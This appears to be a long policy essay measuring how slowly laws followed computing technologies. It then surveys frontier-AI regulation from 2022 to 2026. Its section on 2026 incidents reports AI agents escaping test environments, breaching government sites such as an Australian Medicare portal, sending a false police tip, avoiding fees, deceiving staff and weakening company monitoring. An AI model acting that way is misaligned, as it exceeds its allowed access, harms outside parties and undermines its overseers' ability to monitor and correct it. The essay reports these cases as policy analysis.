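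But haste is only part of the explanation, because Congress had two years to reconsider the 1984 law before it added the disputed phrase in 1986. The phrase replaced wording that punished people who used valid access for purposes that access did not cover. The disputed phrase also did more damage as the law's reach grew. The law first covered government and bank computers, and in 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer on the internet.

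Britain spent longer preparing its act, with two law commissions and a year-long consultation, but still left the same question open. In 1997 a court decided that two police officers had not committed the basic hacking offence when they had the police computer searched for private reasons, nearly the same facts as *Van Buren*. The House of Lords took a stricter view of employees in 1999. According to XpertHR's *Computer misuse*, the ruling means that permission to see one piece of data is not permission to see others of the same kind. British courts had resolved much of the ambiguity within nine years of the act.

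Section 230 has had more serious consequences. Its 26 words leave unclear what happens when a service knows that a post is illegal and leaves it up. They could have meant only that moderation does not make a service a publisher, so the old bookshop rule would still apply after a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected that reading and held that the service was protected even after a complaint. Other courts followed the ruling, and Cox and Wyden later told Kosseff they agreed with it.

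One good reason for the broad reading is that a service liable after every complaint would probably delete anything that anyone complained about, true or not. But the broad reading also hurts people like the man whose former boyfriend impersonated him in false advertisements on the dating app Grindr. About 1,100 men responded, and many came to his home and workplace. He said he had complained to the company about 100 times, and the courts dismissed his lawsuit because of Section 230.

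Congress treated copyright differently. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, and a 1998 statute protects online services from copyright claims over users' uploads only if they meet conditions that include removing the material promptly after a proper complaint. Film studios and record companies were organised and took part in negotiating that law. People who would be defamed or impersonated by strangers years later could not lobby over Section 230 in 1995. When a bill passes quickly because nobody opposes it, the people it will hurt may not yet know who they are.

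Section 230 is still disputed. In 2018 Congress removed some of its protection in cases of sex trafficking. The Verge's *Section 230 turns 30* (2026) describes a campaign to set an expiry date for the law, and trials in which juries will decide whether social media companies are liable for allegedly addictive designs. Representative Ro Khanna told reporters that the First Amendment "doesn't protect an algorithm", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The law separates a service's own words from its users' words, and a system that chooses what people see is hard to place in either category.

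The other quick laws had smaller defects. California did not specify what a breach notice had to contain until 2011, so for eight years a company could comply with a letter that told people almost nothing. A lawyer Cutler interviewed thought the Philippine act was out of date when it passed, and the country did not adopt a full cybercrime law until 2012.

The slow case, software copyright, did not turn out much better. Patry, a copyright scholar, calls it a failed experiment. The 1980 definition protects instructions that "bring about a certain result" in a computer, while another section of the same statute denies protection to processes and methods of operation. Judges have struggled to separate a program's expression from its function ever since. Patry would have preferred a law written specially for software, like the one Congress passed for chip designs in 1984. In *Google v. Oracle*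 (2021), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Google could copy about 11,500 lines of code that programmers use to call on ready-made functions. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the code, and ruled that Google's copying was fair use.

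## How long the gaps lasted, measured the same way

The United States took 27 years to pass a statute on software copyright, and the Philippines took six to pass one on hacking. These figures are hard to compare unless every gap starts and ends at the same kind of event. The typical gap in computing law lasted 19 years when measured from first use to the first binding rule, but 14 months when measured from the triggering event.

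### Thirteen gaps side by side

The table lists the gaps from shortest to longest, under these rules:

- Nobody recorded the year when governments and companies began to keep computer files on people. The middle of the decade, 1965, stands in for it wherever a case concerns personal data.
- A gap closes on the date lawmakers adopted the rule, even if it took effect later.
- The Swedish census of 1970 does not count as a trigger, because it was not a court ruling, accident, scandal or attack.
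- A plus sign marks an open case, whose length is a minimum as of December 2026.

| Case | First use | Trigger | First binding rule | Broad coverage | First use to first rule | Trigger to first rule | First use to broad coverage | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection, Hesse | 1965 | None | 1970 | 1977 | 5 years | – | 12 years | Statute |
| Computer misuse, Philippines | 1994 | Worm, May 2000 | June 2000 | 2000 | 6 years | 41 days | 6 years | Statute |
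| Data protection, Sweden | 1965 | None | 1973 | 1973 | 8 years | – | 8 years | Statute |
| Computer misuse, Britain | 1979 | Court ruling, April 1988 | June 1990 | 1990 | 11 years | 26 months | 11 years | Statute |
| Data protection, France | 1965 | Press scandal, March 1974 | January 1978 | 1978 | 13 years | 46 months | 13 years | Statute |
| Online services, US | 1979 | Court ruling, May 1995 | February 1996 | 1996 | 17 years | 8.5 months | 17 years | Statute |
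| Computer misuse, US | 1965 | Break-ins, August 1983 | October 1984 | 1996 | 19 years | 14 months | 31 years | Statute |
| Cryptography exports, US | 1976 | None | December 1996 | January 2000 | 20 years | – | 23 years | Agency regulation |
| Software copyright, US | 1953 | None | 1980 | 1980 | 27 years | – | 27 years | Statute |
| Breach notification, California | 1965 | Break-in, April 2002 | September 2002 | 2002 | 37 years | under 6 months | 37 years | Statute |
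| Software liability, EU | 1969 | None | 2024 | Open | 55 years | – | 57+ years | EU directive |
| Software liability, US | 1969 | Outage, July 2024 | Open | Open | 57+ years | 28+ months | 57+ years | Contracts |
| General privacy law, US | 1965 | Watergate, 1974 | Open | Open | 61+ years | 52+ years | 61+ years | Sector statutes, FTC cases, state laws |

Some of these entries are debatable. The European directive on product liability leaves out business losses, so by the stricter standard that gap is still open. The American hacking law of 1984 protected few computers, and Congress did not extend it to practically every machine on the internet until 1996. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott describe such delays as normal, since Congress takes up most issues only in brief, infrequent "windows" and may not return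 to a subject for years or decades after acting.

The entry for American privacy law is the most debatable. Congress regulated credit bureaus in 1970 and federal agencies in 1974, so on a generous reading the first binding rule came after five years. The table instead counts only a general law for private companies, which Congress has never passed. Watergate counts as the trigger because the first bill that followed it, Senator Ervin's, would have covered companies too.

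### Why the average of the closed gaps is too short

The eleven closed gaps lasted 19.8 years on average. That average excludes the two longest gaps in the table because they are still open. Including them at their minimum lengths raises the average to 25.8 years, which is still an underestimate.

The error was worse in the past. At the end of 1990, the same set of cases included six closed gaps, which had lasted about 14 years on average, and six open ones. All six of the open gaps have lasted at least 17 years, and two are still open. The average becomes accurate with enough time, but most cases involving a recent technology are still open.

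A gap that is still open has a minimum length, and statisticians have a standard way to use it. *Every Industry Has Done This*, an article by the small AI safety project Failure First, is therefore too pessimistic when it describes the lag for AI as "invisible as a number" because its endpoint has not arrived.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Doctors who run a trial have the same problem, because some patients are still alive when the trial ends. The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a solution in 1958. Their method estimates the share of cases that last longer than any given time *t*:

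S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

Here *n* is the number of gaps still open just before a given length, and *d* is the number that close at that length. Each length at which gaps close contributes one factor, and S(t) is the product of the factors up to *t*. A gap that is still open counts in *n* up to the length observed so far, but never in *d*. The median is the first length at which S(t) falls to one half or less.

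Starting from first use, all thirteen gaps are open just before year 5, when Hesse closes its gap. The first factor is 1 − 1/13, which gives 0.92. Twelve gaps remain just before year 6, when the Philippines closes its gap, so the next factor is 1 − 1/12 and the product falls to 0.85. The rest follow in the same way:

| Length in years | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 27 | 37 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
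| Gaps still open just before (n) | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| S(t) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The median gap is 19 years, the point at which the estimate passes one half. The median of the closed cases alone is 17 years. The difference is small because both open gaps have already lasted longer than every closed one, so their final lengths don't affect the median. The estimate never reaches zero because those two gaps are still open.

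### Starting from the trigger

Eight of the thirteen gaps had a trigger. One of the open cases, American software liability, falls in the middle of the list. Its trigger, the CrowdStrike outage, happened only 28 months ago, so nobody can yet say whether the gap will last longer than the 46 months that France took.

| Time since trigger | Case | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 days | Misuse, Philippines | 8 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
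| under 6 months | Breach notification, California | 7 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
| 8.5 months | Online services, US | 6 | 5/6 | 0.63 |
| 14 months | Misuse, US | 5 | 4/5 | 0.50 |
| 26 months | Misuse, Britain | 4 | 3/4 | 0.38 |
| 28+ months | Software liability, US (open) | – | – | 0.38 |
| 46 months | Data protection, France | 2 | 1/2 | 0.19 |

Just before month 46 only two gaps remain under observation, so France's law halves the estimated share still open. If the outage had happened decades ago and its gap had stayed open, three would have remained and the estimate would have fallen only to 0.25. The method assumes that cases that drop out would have closed at the same rate as those that stayed. That is doubtful for software liability, where sellers' contracts give them a strong reason to resist a rule.

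The median gap lasted 14 months, but the estimate stays at exactly one half from then until month 26, so "between one and two years" is a fairer summary.

The same calculation with broad coverage as the end gives the other two figures:

| Median length | To first binding rule | To broad coverage |
|---|---|---|
| From first use | 19 years | 23 years |
| From trigger | 14 months | 26 months |

The longest of these medians is about twenty times the shortest. The choice of cases does not explain the difference, because the eight gaps that had a trigger have a median of 17 years from first use. Most of the time passed before the trigger, so in Liu's terms, governments took far longer to notice a problem than to act on it.

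The time from trigger to rule may partly reflect how long a legislature needs to pass any bill. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) cites three federal measures on or touching AI, including a training programme for government purchasing staff, that took 435, 445 and 664 days from introduction to enactment. None followed a famous disaster, and the two quickest took about as long as the median time from trigger to rule in the table. But all three bills passed, and most bills never do. An event may matter mainly by helping a bill pass at all.

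### How firm the 19 years are

Some of the uncertain dates do not affect the median. It is still 19 years if computer files on people began in 1960 instead of 1965. It is also 19 years if American courts closed the gap in software liability when they began to treat packaged software as goods, as someone who thinks general law is enough might argue.

The choice of cases affects the median more. Counting the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as America's first privacy rule lowers the median to 17 years, as does adding high-frequency trading (12 years) and driverless cars (6 years). The median rises to 27 years if only Hesse's law is counted from the three European data protection laws and only the US law from the three hacking laws, on the grounds that countries copied one another.

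Thirteen cases are also very few. Even if they had been drawn at random from all the policy gaps in computing, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere from 8 to 55 years, the third-shortest and third-longest gaps in the list. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What filled the gaps

Legislation closed ten of the eleven closed gaps, and an agency's regulation closed the one on cryptography exports. No court precedent or private standard closed any of them, partly because soft law and contracts do not count as binding rules here. Both still had considerable influence while the gaps were open. The Copyright Office registered programs for 16 years before Congress defined them, scientists sent their cryptography papers to the NSA under a voluntary scheme, and contracts still govern most software losses.

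Six of the eleven closed gaps had a trigger. Two triggers were court rulings, three were attacks on computers and one was a newspaper's disclosure of a government plan. Both open gaps also had triggers, but neither led to a general law.

Gaps with a trigger closed a median of 17 years after first use, compared with 20 years for the five without one. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few cases. The lack of a clear difference is compatible with the earlier finding that an event can speed up a bill that already exists.

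Every gap in the table that had no trigger eventually closed, but this is unlikely to be true of all such gaps. A gap that never produced a scandal or a law would hardly appear in any history of computing, so it would probably be missing from the table.

### Earlier tallies

*Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes from 2013, is the best-known informal tally. It estimates gaps of about 30 years for hacking, more than 5 for high-frequency trading and more than 6 for self-driving cars, each counted in a different way.

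*Hacking.* The count in the notes starts in the mid-1960s and has several possible ends. The gap is about 20 years if it ended with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and 25 if it ended in 1990, when Operation Sundevil, the Secret Service's campaign against hackers, became public. The figure of 30 years fits only the last event mentioned, the fine Julian Assange received in 1995 for hacking as a young man. That case was Australian, so the 30-year count starts in one country and ends in another, with a light punishment instead of a law.

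*High-frequency trading.* According to the notes, the American rules of 2010 did little about the problem and serious regulation was still years away. The gap was therefore still open, and the "more than" sign is right. But the notes date from June 2013 and put the trading's takeoff in 2005, so the minimum was eight years, not five. Germany had already passed a law, described in the notes as irrelevant to the main markets. A single figure cannot show that the gap was closed in Germany but open in the United States.

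*Self-driving cars.* The gap is counted from 2005, when several vehicles finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to 2011, when Nevada passed the first law. But a race on a closed course is not real use. When Google announced its cars in autumn 2010, they had already driven more than 100,000 miles on public roads, so the gap between public knowledge and the first law was less than a year. There may not have been a gap at all. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that driverless cars were illegal in all fifty states, while Ryan Calo of Stanford Law School argued that no specific law banned them. If Cowen was right, Google was waiting for permission, which is a regulatory delay rather than a gap.

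The notes' general conclusion, that political systems respond over years and not months, is reasonable. But the end of the gap is defined differently in each of the three cases, so they cannot support a typical length.

Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, a larger and newer attempt, compiled 90 AI safety problems from 2013 to early 2026. For each problem, Failure First looked for the date when someone first documented it, the first non-binding guidance, the first binding law, and the point when a regulator could enforce that law. Open cases are an extreme problem here because only nine of the 90 had reached enforcement, and the headline median of 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years, covers those nine alone. Including the open cases with Kaplan-Meier could only lengthen the median, because each one still under observation adds to *n*, which brings each factor closer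 to one and makes the estimate fall more slowly.

The shortest of the nine cases, at 65 days, is a recall of Waymo's driverless taxis after a near miss with a school bus. The American road safety regulator already had the power to order recalls, so in this case an existing law was applied rather than a gap closed. Failure First also compares its median with the one to three years that aviation regulators need to approve a new type of aircraft, which is again a delay rather than a lag.

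The idea of measuring lags long predates computers. The sociologist William Ogburn called the period between an innovation and society's adjustment to it a "cultural lag", and applied the concept in detail to workers' compensation laws. He dated the need for these laws in the United States to between 1850 and 1870 and their adoption to about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. He based the starting date on estimated harm rather than on when the innovation was first used. About 3.5 million men worked in industry and transport in 1870, and at roughly one death per thousand a year, some 3,500 of them would have died that year. Ogburn thought this was plainly enough to justify a law. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective, and his starting date does depend on a judgment about how many deaths justify a law.

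### Is there a systematic study?

Nobody seems to have measured regulatory lag across many technologies with one method, including gaps that are still open. Liu proposes indicators for robots but reports no measurements. *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) is the closest study, though it covers products rather than computing. It lists the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and made seat belts compulsory. Countries that acted early on one of these were not reliably early on another, and richer countries often did not act sooner. If that holds for computing, a country's record on hacking does little to predict how fast it will regulate something else.

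Data protection is the one computing case with a large sample. *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (Greenleaf, 2015) gives the year of each country's first data protection law, regardless of whether it covered government, business or both. Of the fifteen countries in the European Union when it adopted its data protection directive in October 1995, Finland was the eighth to legislate, in 1987, so the median gap was 22 years from 1965. Hesse, Sweden and France took 5, 8 and 13 years.

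Worldwide, the gap lasted longer still, about 48 years from 1965. Greenleaf and Cottier, in *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, count 10 countries that passed their first data privacy law in the 1970s, 10 in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s, 40 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s. Out of about 200 countries and self-governing territories, the share without a law fell to 95, 90, 80, 60 and 29 percent at the end of each decade. It reached about half around 2013, when *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws* counted 99 countries with laws. Computer files on people appeared much later than 1965 in many of these countries, so their own gaps were shorter.

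Even here the totals depend on what counts as a law. Greenleaf counted 172 countries with data privacy laws by March 2025 (*172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). Actonic (2026), a German data protection company, counted 162 in May 2026, and the IAPP counted 144 (*Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*).

### Which cases became famous

Greenleaf's figures show a bias in the table above. It includes Hesse and Sweden because they were first, and the United States because it is a conspicuous exception. IAPP lists the United States with Pakistan, Bangladesh, Iran and Iraq as the most populous countries without a comprehensive national law. Historians write more about pioneers and laggards than about countries that passed an ordinary law in an ordinary year. A list made from famous cases will therefore contain too many unusually short and unusually long gaps.

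Other collections are skewed toward slow responses. UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning* describes a series of studies by the European Environment Agency on technologies whose danger signals went unheeded. One is leaded petrol, where the agency dates the early warnings to 1922–25 and the phase-down to 1977–95. That half-century gap is real, but the editors were looking for slow responses, so averaging their cases would overstate how long responses usually take.

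The cases also influenced one another, so the thirteen gaps provide less evidence than thirteen independent ones would. California's breach law became a model for other states, and European countries wrote their data protection laws partly to keep data flowing from their neighbours. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the texts of such laws around the world and found them growing more alike, with more near-copies than ever before. They conclude that many countries are emulating others more than learning from them. Outside pressure can also spread laws. *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection* examined a different kind of rule, which stops rival drug makers from relying on the test results that a company gave to regulators, and found that countries were more likely to adopt it if they signed a trade agreement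 with the United States or applied to join the European Union.

The Philippines is the only case from outside the United States and Europe. Every first binding rule in the table dates from 1970 to 2002, except the European directive of 2024, and all of them come from places with working legislatures and a free press. Where officials can act by decree, or where newspapers cannot report a scandal, both the wait for a trigger and the time from trigger to rule could be quite different.

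## What has begun to fill the gap for frontier AI, 2022 to 2026

Chinese officials, who can issue binding rules without a legislative vote, were the first to write rules for AI chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Chinese agencies published rules for such services the following July. The European Union, California and New York have since passed statutes, but as of early December 2026 the United States had no federal statute on frontier AI.

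| Jurisdiction | First binding rule | Adopted | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures on generative AI services | July 2023 | 7 |
| European Union | AI Act | June 2024 | 18 |
| California | SB 53 | September 2025 | 34 |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | 37 |
| United States (federal) | None that lasted | Open | 48+ |

ChatGPT's release is a convenient first-use date, but some software developers had been using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, since 2020. Counting from then would add more than two years to every line.

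### Response times after ChatGPT

A 2026 analysis tried to measure how quickly governments react to AI. For each new ability, it recorded the day a developer announced it, the day a government first recognised it in an official document, and the day a binding rule took effect. It did this for six milestones in language models, driverless cars and protein prediction, in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. The data ran to the end of 2025, and a gap with no rule by then counted as an open case. For ChatGPT, the analysis gives these response times:

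| Government | Days after ChatGPT | What happened on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | about 120 | The privacy regulator acted under existing law |
| China | 258 | New rules took effect |
| United States | 334 | President Biden signed an executive order |
| European Union | 373 | Negotiators agreed on the AI Act |

The European and Chinese dates are not comparable because the European agreement of December 8, 2023 was not binding. The AI Act's duties for companies like OpenAI began on August 2, 2025, 976 days after ChatGPT's release. Counting to the date when duties began, as was done for China, Europe took almost four times as long as China, not one and a half times.

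The analysis also gives China's response time as 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, but both periods end with the same rules. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the Chinese government published a draft of the rules four weeks later, so officials must already have been working on them. Any product released while a law is in preparation will seem to get a fast response. The analysis puts China's median lag at 10.2 months, or 31 months when related milestones are merged, so its medians are not very firm.

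Its count of regulatory events is more informative, rising from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards, although no disaster had happened and press coverage of AI was unusually positive. This is some evidence against the crisis view. But the statistical tests could not show whether public attention caused the new rules or the two rose together.

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

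The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate risky uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. The Snowden disclosures had similarly changed the GDPR, though they were a scandal rather than a popular product.

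Since August 2, 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give firms that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the data it used for training.

Models already on the market have until August 2, 2027.

The act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

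For the first year the Commission could not punish violations. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to assess risks in more detail than the act does. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They can then use the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter,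 and Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the act. As with aircraft software standards, the body that accepts the code as evidence of compliance can also keep a product off the market.

### China's rules

China issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. Companies must use lawfully obtained training data and must not generate content that threatens the state. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not apply to research or to systems not offered to the public in China.

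China closed its gap first, but its measures mainly govern what chatbots say and do little about a developer losing control of a model during testing. For that risk, China has so far relied mostly on nonbinding guidance, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026). On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, November 2026).

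### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

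California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to follow it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not let the state block a model. It covers much of the world's frontier AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California.

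New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law mostly follows California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's legislature has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

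*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These systems are close to part of Ball's proposal for private bodies that work under state supervision.

### Federal measures that did not last

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was the first federal attempt at binding rules. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so these requirements lasted less than fifteen months.

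The second measure controlled exports of AI models, much as the government had once controlled exports of encryption. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to most countries. Weights are the numbers needed to run a model. Like the encryption rule of 2000, this one exempted published material, in this case models with openly available weights. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

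Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order cannot itself preempt a state law, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later. Congress had already declined to preempt state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

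All three measures came from the executive branch alone, as did the rule that freed encryption exports in 2000. Privacy groups warned at the time that a later administration could undo such a rule, as happened with AI after one change of president.

### Voluntary testing and company promises

The Trump administration has offered companies voluntary tests instead of imposing duties. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, lets developers submit a new model for government review 30 days before they release it to operators of critical infrastructure, according to the website Legis1. The review covers the model's capabilities in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. Agencies had until August 1 to design classified tests that decide which models qualify, according to the law firm Akin in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

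The *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on September 29. According to the roundup, the accord commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The roundup also describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, which three federal agencies published on October 16. They include limiting the network access of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using a computer) and keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach.

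Companies had already begun writing their own rules. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks. This fits the private-rules view fairly well, because the frameworks existed two years before any American statute, and SB 53 then made it a legal duty to publish and follow one.

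But voluntary promises are easy to change. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and said three days later that, because of safety concerns, it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. About seven weeks after that, it released a successor (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026).

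In September, four subscribers to AI services also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over the promise to slow down, alleging that a coordinated slowdown violated existing antitrust law. Ball had pointed out this problem, and a statute requiring the slowdown would largely remove it.

### Old law applied to new systems

Italy's data protection authority was faster than any legislature. On March 30, 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, arguing that the company had no legal basis for using personal data in training and no way to keep out young children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The regulator could act quickly because the GDPR had been in force for almost five years. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so it would have given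 the regulator little basis to act against a model that helped someone build a weapon.

The FTC is using its general consumer protection power in the same way. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As in the GeoCities case, much will depend on what the companies promised their customers.

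American courts have begun to hear product liability suits over chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on either question.

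In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California on similar grounds, and other families followed. These plaintiffs can avoid the economic loss rule because their claims involve a death. A company that loses only money when an AI agent makes a mistake will usually be limited to the remedies in its contract.

In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive will cover such software from December 9, and in September Italy issued a decree on liability under the AI Act, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen.

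### The incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their systems had broken into or misused other people's computers, mostly during testing. No one has reported deaths, but these cases are the clearest candidates so far for a trigger.

Representative Erin Houchin said that in July an advanced system escaped its developer's test environment and reached outside systems (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model reaching outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites.

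One of the OpenAI cases was a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September and that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", though its direct effects were minor. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16. On October 20 OpenAI described agents that had deceived staff and weakened the company's monitoring.

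On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and avoided a fee for public voter data in Georgia.

The existing laws handled these cases poorly. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody probably does not have to be reported. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Commission apparently disagrees or wants to settle the question, since it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters report (December 2026) that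 cites Bloomberg.

Almost everything else that followed was voluntary or rested on older law. Besides the White House accord, the ten practices and the subpoenas, twenty governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, which is not binding. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. California's two new laws on evaluators and auditors came during these months, but legislators had introduced both in early 2025. By December 5 the incidents had not led to a new binding statute in the United States.

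### The House bills

On June 4, 2026, before the incidents, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

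In return, the draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explained that this would displace, among others, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft made the federal standard a maximum rather than a minimum, the same complaint that has held up federal privacy bills. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes Democrats as divided between compromising with Republicans and holding out for sweeping regulation.

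The sponsors then split off the frontier safety part, rewrote it and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes three tiers of developers, each of which must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
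| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pass a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Pay a licensed outside body to assess risks continuously |

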